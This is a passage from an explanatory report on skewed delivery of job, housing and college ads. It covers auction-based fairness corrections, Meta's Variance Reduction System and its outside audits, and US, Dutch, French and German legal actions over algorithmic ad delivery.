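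Who pays depends on whether the platform charges the employer for the extra 4 cents. The table gives the average change for each impression offered to a woman, assuming the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won.

| Who funds the extra 4 cents | Employer's profit | Retailer's profit | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, as a credit | +2.0 cents | −2.0 cents | −1.4 cents |
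| Employer, by bidding $1.04 | −1.4 cents | −2.0 cents | +2.0 cents |

If the employer bids more, it pays an average of about $1.01 for impressions it values at $1.00. The retailer loses 2 cents either way, because it wins fewer impressions and pays more for those it wins.

Suppose Alice and Beth are equally qualified women, and the retailer always bids $1.03 for Alice and $1.05 for Beth. Before the correction, the employer bid $1.00 and lost both auctions. With its bid corrected to $1.04, it wins every auction for Alice and none for Beth. The correction closes the gap between men and women, but two similar women who used to see the same ad now see different ones.

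The correction can also show different ads to a man and a woman whom the advertisers value identically. If the retailer bids $1.02 for each of them, neither sees the job ad before the correction. Afterward, the woman sees it and the man still doesn't.

A different group target wouldn't solve this, because shifting bids only changes the price at which the employer starts to win. Celis and colleagues consider some freedom within groups essential, since an employer may reasonably pay more to reach a woman who is looking for work. But the same freedom allows a 2% difference in a retailer's bids to decide whether Beth ever sees the job ad. Smaller groups would help only partly, and the number of groups grows quickly when a platform combines sex, race and age. With a smoother auction rule, Alice and Beth could have almost the same chance of seeing the ad.

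### Levelling down

The platform could also equalise the job ad's audience by subtracting 4 cents from the employer's bids for men. The ad would then reach 16% of both groups. Men would lose most of their impressions and women would gain none, which is called levelling down. As a compromise, the platform could add 2 cents to the bids for women and subtract 2 cents from the bids for men, and the ad would reach 50% of each group. All three solutions would meet a target for the make-up of an ad's audience, like the one Celis and colleagues use.

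*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulates which solution a profit-seeking platform would choose. It uses the yes-or-no model described earlier from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which reprints the paper. The platform earns α if a person clicks on the job ad and β if it uses the slot for something else. Without a fairness rule, it shows the job ad to people whose probability of clicking is above β/α.

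In one scenario, men and women are equally likely to click, with an average probability just under 5%. A click is worth 20 cents to the platform. The alternative is worth 3 cents for a man, but may be worth much more for a woman because retailers compete for her attention. If equal proportions of men and women must see the job ad, the most profitable choice is to show it to people whose click probability is above

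(β for men + β for women) / 2α.

The percentages below follow from these formulas and the paper's settings.

| Value of the alternative for a woman | No fairness rule: men | No fairness rule: women | Equal proportions: each sex | Equal proportions, same total impressions: each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| $0.10 | 9.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| $0.30 | 9.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
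| $0.40 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

The fairness rule helps women when competition to show them ads is mild, but when it is intense, the platform makes more money by taking the job ad away from men than by showing it to women. In the simulations, nobody saw the job ad once showing a woman another ad was worth about 35 cents.

Baumann and colleagues prevent this by requiring the job ad to receive as many impressions in total as it would have without the fairness rule. The platform can then reach parity only by moving impressions from men to women. In the last row of the table, this requirement raises the cost of parity from 1.3% to 3.0% of the platform's income from these slots. Men still lose half their impressions, but women gain as many as men lose.

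A regulator would have to know how many impressions the ad would have received without the correction. The platform could estimate this by leaving a random sample of auctions uncorrected. Baumann and colleagues also warn that platforms might pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulators stop them. Imana and colleagues point out that the 2022 settlement between Meta and the US government does not prevent levelling down.

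Parity also costs the platform more when one group is less likely to click. In another scenario, women's average click probability was about a tenth of men's, and showing the ad to equal proportions of both cost the platform 4% of its income. Equalising the click rates of the men and women who saw the ad cost only about 0.01%, because it barely changed who saw the ad.

In the model, the platform predicts clicks perfectly and the alternative is equally valuable for every woman. On a real platform, some women would be cheaper to reach than others, so parity might cost less.

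### When rivals respond

All these calculations hold rival advertisers' behaviour fixed. In *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay let an employer and a retailer adjust their spending in response to the rules. The employer values everyone equally, while the retailer values some people more. Each advertiser's share of a group's impressions equals its share of the spending on that group.

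Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The employer spends $50 on each group, and the retailer spends $50 on men and $100 on women. The employer gets half of men's impressions but only a third of women's. If the platform counts the employer's $50 for women as $100, the employer gets half of each group's impressions.

Yuan and colleagues found that requiring the employer to treat both groups equally, without this boost, can weaken competition and sometimes widen the gap. The boost can make advertisers compete harder and may increase the platform's revenue. INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, explains that the boost removes advertisers' incentive to concentrate on different groups to avoid competing with each other.

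This result is theoretical, and it comes from a model in which each advertiser's share of impressions changes gradually as bids change. In a highest-bid-wins auction, a small boost might change nothing or might win the employer all of a group's impressions, so revenue could respond differently.

A correction also may not last when bidding is automated. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) warns that more informative predictions can change how hard advertisers compete and who has access to impressions. A shift that balances a job ad's audience today could therefore be too large or too small after the platform updates its prediction model.

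## Did Meta's Variance Reduction System make delivery fairer?

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) made delivery fairer by the measure that Meta and the US government agreed on. It adjusts bids for every US housing ad on Meta's platforms, and in outside tests it brought audiences much closer to the eligible population. In the same tests, each dollar reached fewer people with the system on, and the system had a much smaller effect on ads labelled as job or credit ads.

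### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing ad system discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled, and the court approved the agreement on 27 June. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty then available under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. The settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences, a tool that looked for people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery.

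Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads in January 2023. Austin (2023) announced its extension to US job and credit ads that October in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, and said housing and job ads in Canada would follow within days. The settlement covers only housing, so Meta set its own standards for the rest.

### How the system measures a gap

The system compares two figures for each demographic group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received on Meta in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

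variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, added up over the groups.

Suppose a landlord's ad targets 10,000 women and 10,000 men. In the past month, each woman saw 300 ads and each man saw 200, so women account for 3 million of the 5 million impressions and their eligible ratio is 60%. The ad then gets 2,000 impressions, and 900 go to women, so their delivery ratio is 45%. The variance is ½(|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15%. To close the gap, 300 impressions would have to go to women instead of men.

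Half the people in this audience are women, but the target is 60% because women saw more ads. Meta explains that it can't predict who will open its apps during a campaign, so it relies on recent impressions. As a result, people who use Facebook less have less influence on the target. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the civil rights group Upturn, that a fairness target shouldn't depend on past ad delivery at all.

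For race, the formula uses four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other. An ad can meet a 10% limit without reaching any African Americans. If their eligible ratio is 10% and the ad matches the eligible ratios for two of the other three groups, its variance is exactly 10%.

### Estimating race

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't ask for their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and zip code with census statistics to give a probability for each racial group. Meta assigns someone to a group if that group's probability is above 50%.

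Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the method classifies 20% of Black users as white and 10% of white users as Black, in an audience with only these two groups. If Black users' true eligible ratio is 40% and their true delivery ratio is 54%, the true variance is 14%. Meta would measure the ratios as 38% and 47.8%, a variance of 9.8%, and the ad would pass a test with a 10% limit.

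### How the system changes bids

Meta's engineers describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results.

1. Before launch, Meta trains a model in a simulation, where it tries out bid increases and learns which of them reduce variance.
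2. When a new ad starts running, the system leaves the first batch of impressions alone and counts how many went to each group.
3. It adds random noise to the counts to protect viewers' privacy.
4. In later auctions, the model receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer's past behaviour, along with a signal of which groups have received too many or too few impressions. It then decides whether to raise the ad's bid. The system can also lower the bid for viewers it would otherwise leave alone.
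5. After each further batch, the system counts again and updates the signal.

The reward for a batch is the number of impressions that went to groups that were behind, minus the number that went to groups that were ahead. If women were behind and men were ahead, and 60 of the next 100 impressions went to women and 40 to men, the reward would be 20. The reward doesn't depend on what the impressions cost or how many different people saw the ad.

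A bid increase multiplies the part of an ad's score that comes from its bid and predicted response. In the earlier example, the recruitment agency's ad scored 20 cents (18 from its bid and predicted response, and 2 for quality) and the shoe shop's scored 23. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the agency's 18 cents to 21.6 and its total score to 23.6, enough to win.

The model never receives the viewer's race or sex, but Meta acknowledges that the summaries of behaviour it uses probably correlate with both. Two women with different browsing habits may therefore be treated differently, even if they are equally suited to a home or a job. When the model raises a bid, Meta intends the ad to win the auction, so the highest bid still wins, but the system changes who benefits from that rule.

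Separate models handle sex and race, and a set of rules combines their decisions. The two goals can conflict, because showing an ad to one more person may narrow the gap by race but widen the gap by sex.

### Meta's case for the design

Meta had already removed data that directly identified protected characteristics from the models behind housing, job and credit ads. It argues that this can't solve the whole problem, because people's own preferences may reflect past discrimination. It therefore chose to correct skewed delivery, whatever the cause. Competition, a burst of traffic, chance or a biased prediction could all produce the same skew, and Meta says they are hard to tell apart.

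Timmaraju and colleagues defend the eligible audience as a baseline because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers choose their audiences and the baseline doesn't depend on Meta's ranking software. An ad for flats in Chicago still goes to people the landlord wants to reach. They add that the baseline fits two common definitions of fairness. If the targeted audience is the people who qualify for an ad, equal delivery within it gives qualified people an equal chance. If targeting only roughly indicates who might be interested, the baseline amounts to group parity.

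Meta's researchers chose reinforcement learning for the Variance Reduction System because the system gets its feedback late, in batches and with noise. After trying it on live traffic, they reported a significant improvement in variance.

### Targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement requires only a set percentage of housing ads to have a variance within 10%, and a set percentage to have one within 5%, with targets that rose during 2023. The Justice Department said Meta would be under court supervision until 27 June 2026 and would have to give the reviewer any information needed to verify compliance.

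The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the government's consent. The table covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The results come from Guidehouse's first and fifth reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

| Variance | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
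| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions, and Guidehouse verified compliance in the three reports in between. The rise from 2023 to 2024 isn't a reliable measure of progress, because Meta changed which ads it counted. In 2023 it counted only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, but from 2024 it also counted ads that started earlier and finished within the period.

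For each ad, Guidehouse received the number of impressions per group and recalculated the variance, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It couldn't check those numbers against records of individual users or impressions, so it tested parts of Meta's process on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no data on costs. Guidehouse also didn't need to establish how the ads would have performed without the VRS, since the settlement only required it to check whether Meta had met the targets.

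In the first report's test on invented data, 96.0% of the ads were within 10% variance by race without the privacy noise, compared with an average of 85.3% with it. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. The noise made Meta's results look worse in this test, but Guidehouse later identified conditions in which it could make them look better. Guidehouse concluded that these conditions did not affect its verification of the 2024 results.

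Guidehouse also recalculated the 2024 results, counting ads with certain data problems as failures. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within 10% variance by race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly and that small data problems didn't decide the outcome. It can't confirm the impression counts Meta supplied or the accuracy of Meta's estimates of users' race.

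### The same ad with and without the system

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from the outside by running two identical copies of each ad, one labelled as a housing ad and the other unlabelled. Meta turns the system on when an advertiser declares an ad to be about housing, so only the labelled copy ran with it. The researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads and may reject an ad without it.

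Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with the goal of attracting clicks. Its audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Testing the six ads separately for race and sex, on three audiences each, produced 36 pairs. Every ad received at least 1,100 impressions, well above the 300 at which the settlement's targets start to apply.

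Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The VRS made less difference to the variance by sex, which was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without it. The system reduced the variance further in some of those tests.

The auditors picked ads they expected to skew, such as one for a hair product associated with Black women, so ordinary housing ads may need less correction. But the test shows that the system can correct a large racial skew within a day.

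#### The estimated baseline

Only Meta knows the true eligible ratio for each audience. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads with the VRS on, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is partly circular, because if the system had missed Meta's target by the same amount every time, the estimate would have been wrong by that amount and the error would have been undetectable.

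The auditors had one independent check on their estimates, the audience that Meta matched to their lists. It was 43% Black and 45% men, very close to the estimates. These figures count people without weighting them by the number of ads they see, so they could still differ from the true eligible ratio. An error of a few points wouldn't change the main result, because in the 15 race tests where variance was below 5%, the true baseline could be another 5 points away and variance would still be within 10%.

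The auditors also targeted the two copies of an ad to different lists of voters so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one list than for the other, so the auditors repeated each test on three audiences.

### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the VRS lowered mean reach by 9.82% and raised the average cost per person reached by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the drop in reach, because the budget was fixed. Reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%.

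The recruitment agency example suggests how this could happen. The agency values the impression at 18 cents, but to beat the shoe shop, its bid and predicted response must together contribute 21 cents, on top of its 2 cents for quality. If Meta charges the smallest bid that would have won, the agency pays 21 cents for an impression it values at 18, and its budget runs out sooner. Meta says the multipliers "do not necessarily change how much advertisers pay", because the price also depends on competing ads and other factors. The experiments suggest that advertisers usually pay more per person, though Meta doesn't show them how much of their cost comes from the VRS.

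Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs of hair-product ads. They expected the VRS to reduce the number of Black people and women who saw the ads, and it did. But in four of the six pairs, the number of white people or men who saw them fell too. In another pair, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, and the other group didn't gain a similar number of viewers. Baumann and colleagues had predicted this levelling down in simulations, and here it happened on a real platform.

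These were small, one-day campaigns, and the VRS took a few hours to have an effect. A longer campaign would give the system more time to adjust, so the cost might be higher or lower. The tests also provide little evidence about large advertisers.

### Job and credit ads

Most of the evidence of skew described earlier comes from job ads, where the VRS appears to be weaker. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad with each of the three labels on three audiences.

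| Label | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The job and credit versions had a variance of at least 13% from the estimated baseline of 42%, above the limit that most housing ads must meet. The auditors conclude that Meta applies more lenient standards where the settlement doesn't bind it. Meta hasn't published its targets for these ads, and a single hair-product ad can't establish how the system treats job ads in general. Still, the results were consistent across the three audiences, and the gap between the housing version and the other two is large.

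Besides turning on the VRS for ads labeled as housing, Meta says it removes sensitive data from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. Removing the data probably explains little of the drop from above 60% to 44% for housing ads, because the audiences for job and credit ads changed only slightly.

### What the settlement allows

Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

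The settlement counts impressions instead of people. In an extreme case, if men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. In Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign, the women who saw the ad saw it more often than the men who did, so counting impressions understated the gap in reach. The auditors recommend calculating variance from the number of different people reached.

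The terms also leave a gap by counting every ad equally towards the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta may leave 19% of ads above the 10% limit for race, and it can choose which ones. In the auditors' sample of nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total, the 19% of ads with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of them. If Meta left those ads uncorrected, the system could meet its target while about four fifths of impressions had no protection, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random.

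Nobody has shown that Meta does this, and spending on housing ads may be less concentrated than spending on political ads. Guidehouse's figures offer a little evidence against it. In 2024, 85.5% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% variance by race, compared with 83.8% of all housing ads with at least 300 impressions, so ads with fewer impressions did slightly worse. But these figures don't separate an ad with 2,000 impressions from one with 2 million. Guidehouse could check for selective exemptions by comparing ads that met the limit with those that didn't, as Imana and colleagues recommend. They also suggest separate targets for small and large advertisers.

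The settlement doesn't rule out levelling down either. Like Baumann and colleagues, Imana and colleagues propose barring the correction from reducing an ad's total impressions. They also suggest that Meta share the extra cost by changing how it scores or prices these ads.

Ebadolahi, whose guide draws on the auditors' study, adds that the system doesn't protect against discrimination on grounds such as disability or national origin, both of which the government's complaint included. It also doesn't account for combinations of characteristics. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. No Black women see the ad, but its variance is zero by both race and sex.

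### Splitting the budget

To test whether the higher cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times, with the same six ads as before.

In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women than the VRS campaign did, at a lower cost per person. The auditors don't give an average gain. They report reach and cost but no figures for variance, so it isn't clear whether the split campaigns matched the eligible ratios as closely as the VRS campaign did. They caution that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach.

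The small campaigns probably had better reach because each could buy the cheapest impressions within its own group, while the VRS had to win auctions the ad would otherwise have lost. Whatever the reason, the result is strong evidence that Meta could correct skew at a lower cost to advertisers, at least for small campaigns with two racial groups.

Most advertisers couldn't use this method themselves, since they don't know their audience's race and Meta bans targeting by sex for housing, job and credit ads. Meta could do it for them using the VRS's estimates of race, and it already offers tools that divide budgets automatically. With two sexes and the settlement's four racial groups, each ad would need eight campaigns. A $20 budget would leave $2.50 for each campaign, and Gelauff and colleagues found that very small campaigns cost more per result. Imana and colleagues present budget splitting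 as a sign that better options exist, not as a finished replacement. Their paper includes no response from Meta.

### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, a date that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of US civil rights cases, also lists. No public source shows whether oversight ended on schedule, ended early or was extended, or whether Meta has changed the system since.

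The public compliance figures stop 22 months before the settlement ended. The Justice Department last updated its case summary in January 2025, and the latest compliance report it lists covers May to August 2024. Five more four-month reporting periods should have ended before the settlement did. The absence of those reports from an old page doesn't mean that Meta missed any.

If the settlement expired as planned, Meta no longer has to meet its targets for housing ads or pay a reviewer to check them. Meta would then be free to decide how much variance to allow for housing ads, as it is for job and credit ads.

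## Who answers for unequal delivery when no advertiser intended it?

In the United States, the Netherlands and France, people who object to skewed ad delivery have brought complaints against Meta rather than the advertisers, with some success. None of the decisions is a binding finding that Meta broke the law. The Dutch and French equality bodies can only give opinions and recommendations in these cases, and the US judge ruled before hearing any evidence.

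### Intended and unintended discrimination

US lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In guidance for employers, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights says recruitment software discriminates directly if it selects people by a characteristic such as race, age or sex, which is nearly always illegal. It discriminates indirectly if it uses a criterion that looks harmless but makes it harder for a protected group to get a job. The institute's example is software that rejects anyone with a gap in their CV, which women have relatively often.

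Ad auctions fit neither category well. In the earlier example, an employer's job ad reached 84% of men and 16% of women because a retailer bid about 4 cents more for women. The employer treated men and women identically, and the platform applied the same rule to every bid. The retailer was selling household goods and had no interest in who saw the job ad. It would be hard to prove that any of the three intended to keep the job ad from women.

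A claim about unequal effects doesn't require proof of intent, but a US plaintiff still has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. In this example, that practice could be the retailer's higher bids, the employer's low bid or the highest-bid-wins rule. On a real platform, it could also be the predictions behind the bids. As the audits showed, someone who sees only the ad's audience can't tell these causes apart.

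The employer may also bear some responsibility. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights tells employers that they are responsible when their recruitment software discriminates. If the same reasoning applied to ads, an employer whose Facebook report showed an audience of 96% men would struggle to claim it didn't know. But the employer couldn't see the race of its viewers, and Meta wouldn't let it bid more for women.

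### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group based in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in February 2025 over ads for colleges. Its *Complaint* (2025) relies on the 2024 audit, in which Facebook showed for-profit college ads to an audience with a larger share of Black people than the audience for public university ads. The group claims that Meta delivers college ads partly according to race, or to information that stands in for race. Alternatively, it claims that Meta's system has a discriminatory effect even if the system is neutral.

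The group alleges that Meta has plenty of clues to a user's race. Meta records which Facebook groups people join, including one called "Common Black College Application". Its tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, registered clicks related to students' ethnicity. The complaint doesn't establish that the delivery models used either clue.

The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act prohibits businesses that serve the public from denying people equal enjoyment of their services because of race. The Act covers free services and businesses with no physical premises in the District. The Equal Rights Center argues that personalised ads are part of the service users receive in exchange for their data. It brought its case against Meta under the District's consumer protection law, which lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers and can treat a violation of the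 Human Rights Act as an unfair trade practice. The Center also accuses Meta of deceiving users about how it chooses ads.

Meta asked the Superior Court of the District of Columbia to dismiss the case, but Judge Yvonne Williams refused in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* of 24 July 2025. The table summarises her answers to Meta's main arguments under the District's laws.

| Meta's argument | Judge Williams's answer |
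|---|---|
| The group doesn't represent any specific consumers | Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District are a specific enough class |
| A narrower rule on discriminatory notices should apply, and it would bar the claim | That rule concerns ads indicating that a business will refuse to serve someone, and the group doesn't allege this |
| The group hasn't adequately alleged intent or an unjustified unequal effect | The group has identified a practice, steering ads by algorithm, and connected it to a disparity |
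| The group hasn't identified any misleading statements | Meta said it matched ads to users by relevance and value, which could mislead users if it also used race |

#### The Section 230 defence

Meta also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law under which an online service can't be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The colleges had written the ads, so Meta argued that it wasn't liable.

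Williams followed another judge of the same court, who had ruled that Section 230 protects a social media company only from claims over harm that arises from particular third-party content. The Equal Rights Center objected to Meta's choice of who saw the college ads, not to what the ads said. Williams also rejected the argument that there would have been nothing to steer without the colleges' ads, so Section 230 applies.

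Other courts may disagree. David Shipton, a lawyer at Global Witness, describes a contrary decision in *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the child of a man murdered in the 2015 attack on a Charleston church argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted content that radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform keeps its immunity when an algorithm ranks or recommends harmful content.

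The posts in the Charleston case were harmful because of what they said, while a college ad does harm only when the platform shows it to one group and withholds the alternatives. But both plaintiffs objected to an algorithm's choice of audience, and an appeals court could decide that choosing an audience is part of publishing. Williams noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the point. Meta had also not asked her to depart from the earlier ruling, so the two sides had not fully argued the question.

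#### What the judge didn't have to decide

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Williams made no finding that Meta discriminated.

Williams's order is less useful against unintended skew than David Brody suggests. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, reads the order as accepting both of the group's theories. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025), he calls it a model for using state law against algorithmic discrimination. But when Williams discussed unequal effects, she identified the practice as steering ads to Black users "based upon their actual or perceived race", which isn't a neutral practice. She didn't decide whether Meta would be liable if its models didn't use race and competition between advertisers produced the gap, and she didn't consider whether relevance could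 justify the gap.

She ordered Meta to answer the complaint by 14 August 2025. Brody described the case as pending that November. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, the plaintiff's lawyers say the case aims, among other things, to end discriminatory steering of education ads, but they report no outcome there. It is unclear how far the case had progressed by late 2026.

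### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government's case against Meta ended in the 2022 settlement, so no judge decided whether skewed delivery of housing ads was illegal. Another federal case based on unequal effects now looks unlikely, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. His executive order can't repeal a law passed by Congress, and it doesn't stop private groups from suing or states from suing under their own laws. The federal government could also still sue a platform that knowingly used race to choose an ad's audience, since that would be intentional discrimination.

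Brody argues that state consumer protection law can fill some of the gap, because unfair trade practice claims have a different legal test from disparate impact claims. The related claim of deception has a precedent in two 1968 cases, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they wouldn't rent to Black tenants.

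A deception claim may do little to change delivery, though. If Meta told users plainly that the ads they see may depend on race or sex, it would have a better defence against that claim, and the ads could keep going to the same people. Telling users would not give Meta the same defence against the Equal Rights Center's discrimination claim.

### The Dutch decision

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Dutch users. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought the complaint.

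According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute treated showing job ads on Facebook as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, which made Meta responsible for providing it without discrimination. Once the Institute accepted Global Witness's tests as grounds to presume discrimination, Meta had to disprove it. That burden of proof matters because Meta holds the bids and predictions, while the complainants could see only who received the ads.

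Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be part of the algorithm and hadn't refuted that this could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that because the algorithm learns from clicks, it can build up a biased profile of a user and reinforce a stereotype if nobody monitors it.

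The Institute concluded that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far its ad algorithm stereotypes people and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta hadn't shown that it had done so. This duty suits an auction better than trying to establish who caused the unequal delivery. In the example of the employer and the retailer, the platform could notice that few women were seeing the job ad and correct its delivery, whether or not its predictions had caused the gap.

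The Institute called the discrimination indirect, although Meta had acknowledged that gender could be an input. Under the Institute's own guidance, software that selects people by sex discriminates directly. One reason for the label is that the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination. Another is that an input can be available to a model without determining who sees a particular ad, and outsiders couldn't check how the model used it. The distinction could matter in court, because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination but has far less room to justify direct discrimination.

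Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı, but the Institute ruled on the case anyway. It didn't uphold a separate complaint that the ads also discriminated by age. Meta declined to comment to CNN on the decision. In 2023, it had told CNN that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint was about delivery, not targeting.

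The decision isn't legally binding, though experts told CNN that a court would have to consider it if the complainants took the case further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, said it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change certain algorithms. The complainants had also taken the matter to the Dutch and French data protection authorities. In October 2026, Bureau Clara Wichmann's Berty Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that this was the first time a European equality body had confirmed that a big technology company had such a duty of care. She didn't mention a follow-up lawsuit, a fine or any change to Facebook's delivery in the Netherlands.

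### The French decision

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports its finding that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which it classed as indirect discrimination. The wording again mixes direct and indirect discrimination, since treating people differently because of their gender sounds direct.

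According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, the Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the decision. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the company had three months, until early 2026, to fix the problem, but it does not report whether Meta changed anything.

### Does the Frankfurt ruling matter?

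A German court has since ruled that Meta's auction gives it control over what people see, though the case did not involve discrimination. Scammers had run ads on Facebook and Instagram using the name and face of Thomas Kehl, co-founder of the financial education brand Finanzfluss. On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered Meta to pay damages and stop distributing such ads, with a fine of up to €250,000 possible for each future violation (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*).

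Meta had relied on the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that users store on it, as long as the service acts quickly once it knows about the material. Meta described itself as a neutral provider of infrastructure. The court disagreed because Meta's ad auction and feed algorithms determine what users see.

The ruling has little direct relevance to discrimination. According to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (Nicolas, 2026), the court found violations of personality rights and held Meta responsible for ads that were themselves unlawful. A job ad for a truck driver is lawful however the platform delivers it. The Dutch Institute didn't need to hold Meta responsible for anyone else's content, because it treated delivery as Meta's own service.

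The ruling could still help someone who complains about skewed ad delivery. If a platform argued that advertisers' bids and users' clicks alone produced the unequal audience, the complainant could cite the Frankfurt court's view that running the auction is a form of control. The court also ordered Meta to disclose how many views each fake ad received and how much Meta earned from it. Complainants in a discrimination case would want similar records, broken down by sex or race, but would need their own legal grounds to demand them.

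The judgment isn't final. ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta is considering legal action.

### Is relevance a good defence?

The platforms' best argument is that relevance reflects what people do. If women click on fewer ads for truck driving jobs, even an accurate system will show them fewer of those ads, and equal delivery would make the ads perform worse. A system that uses each person's behaviour could rely less on stereotypes than a human recruiter does, because it could show the truck driving job to a woman who reads about trucks. Brody says Meta also maintains that any discrepancies will even out at scale.

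Brody replies with two Supreme Court cases about segregated trains. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1941), the Court held that lower demand from Black passengers couldn't justify denying them equal treatment. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), it held that a railroad couldn't justify refusing service to one passenger by showing that similar passengers were served on average. By the same reasoning, a woman who wants to drive trucks loses an opportunity even if the platform is right that most women don't want to.

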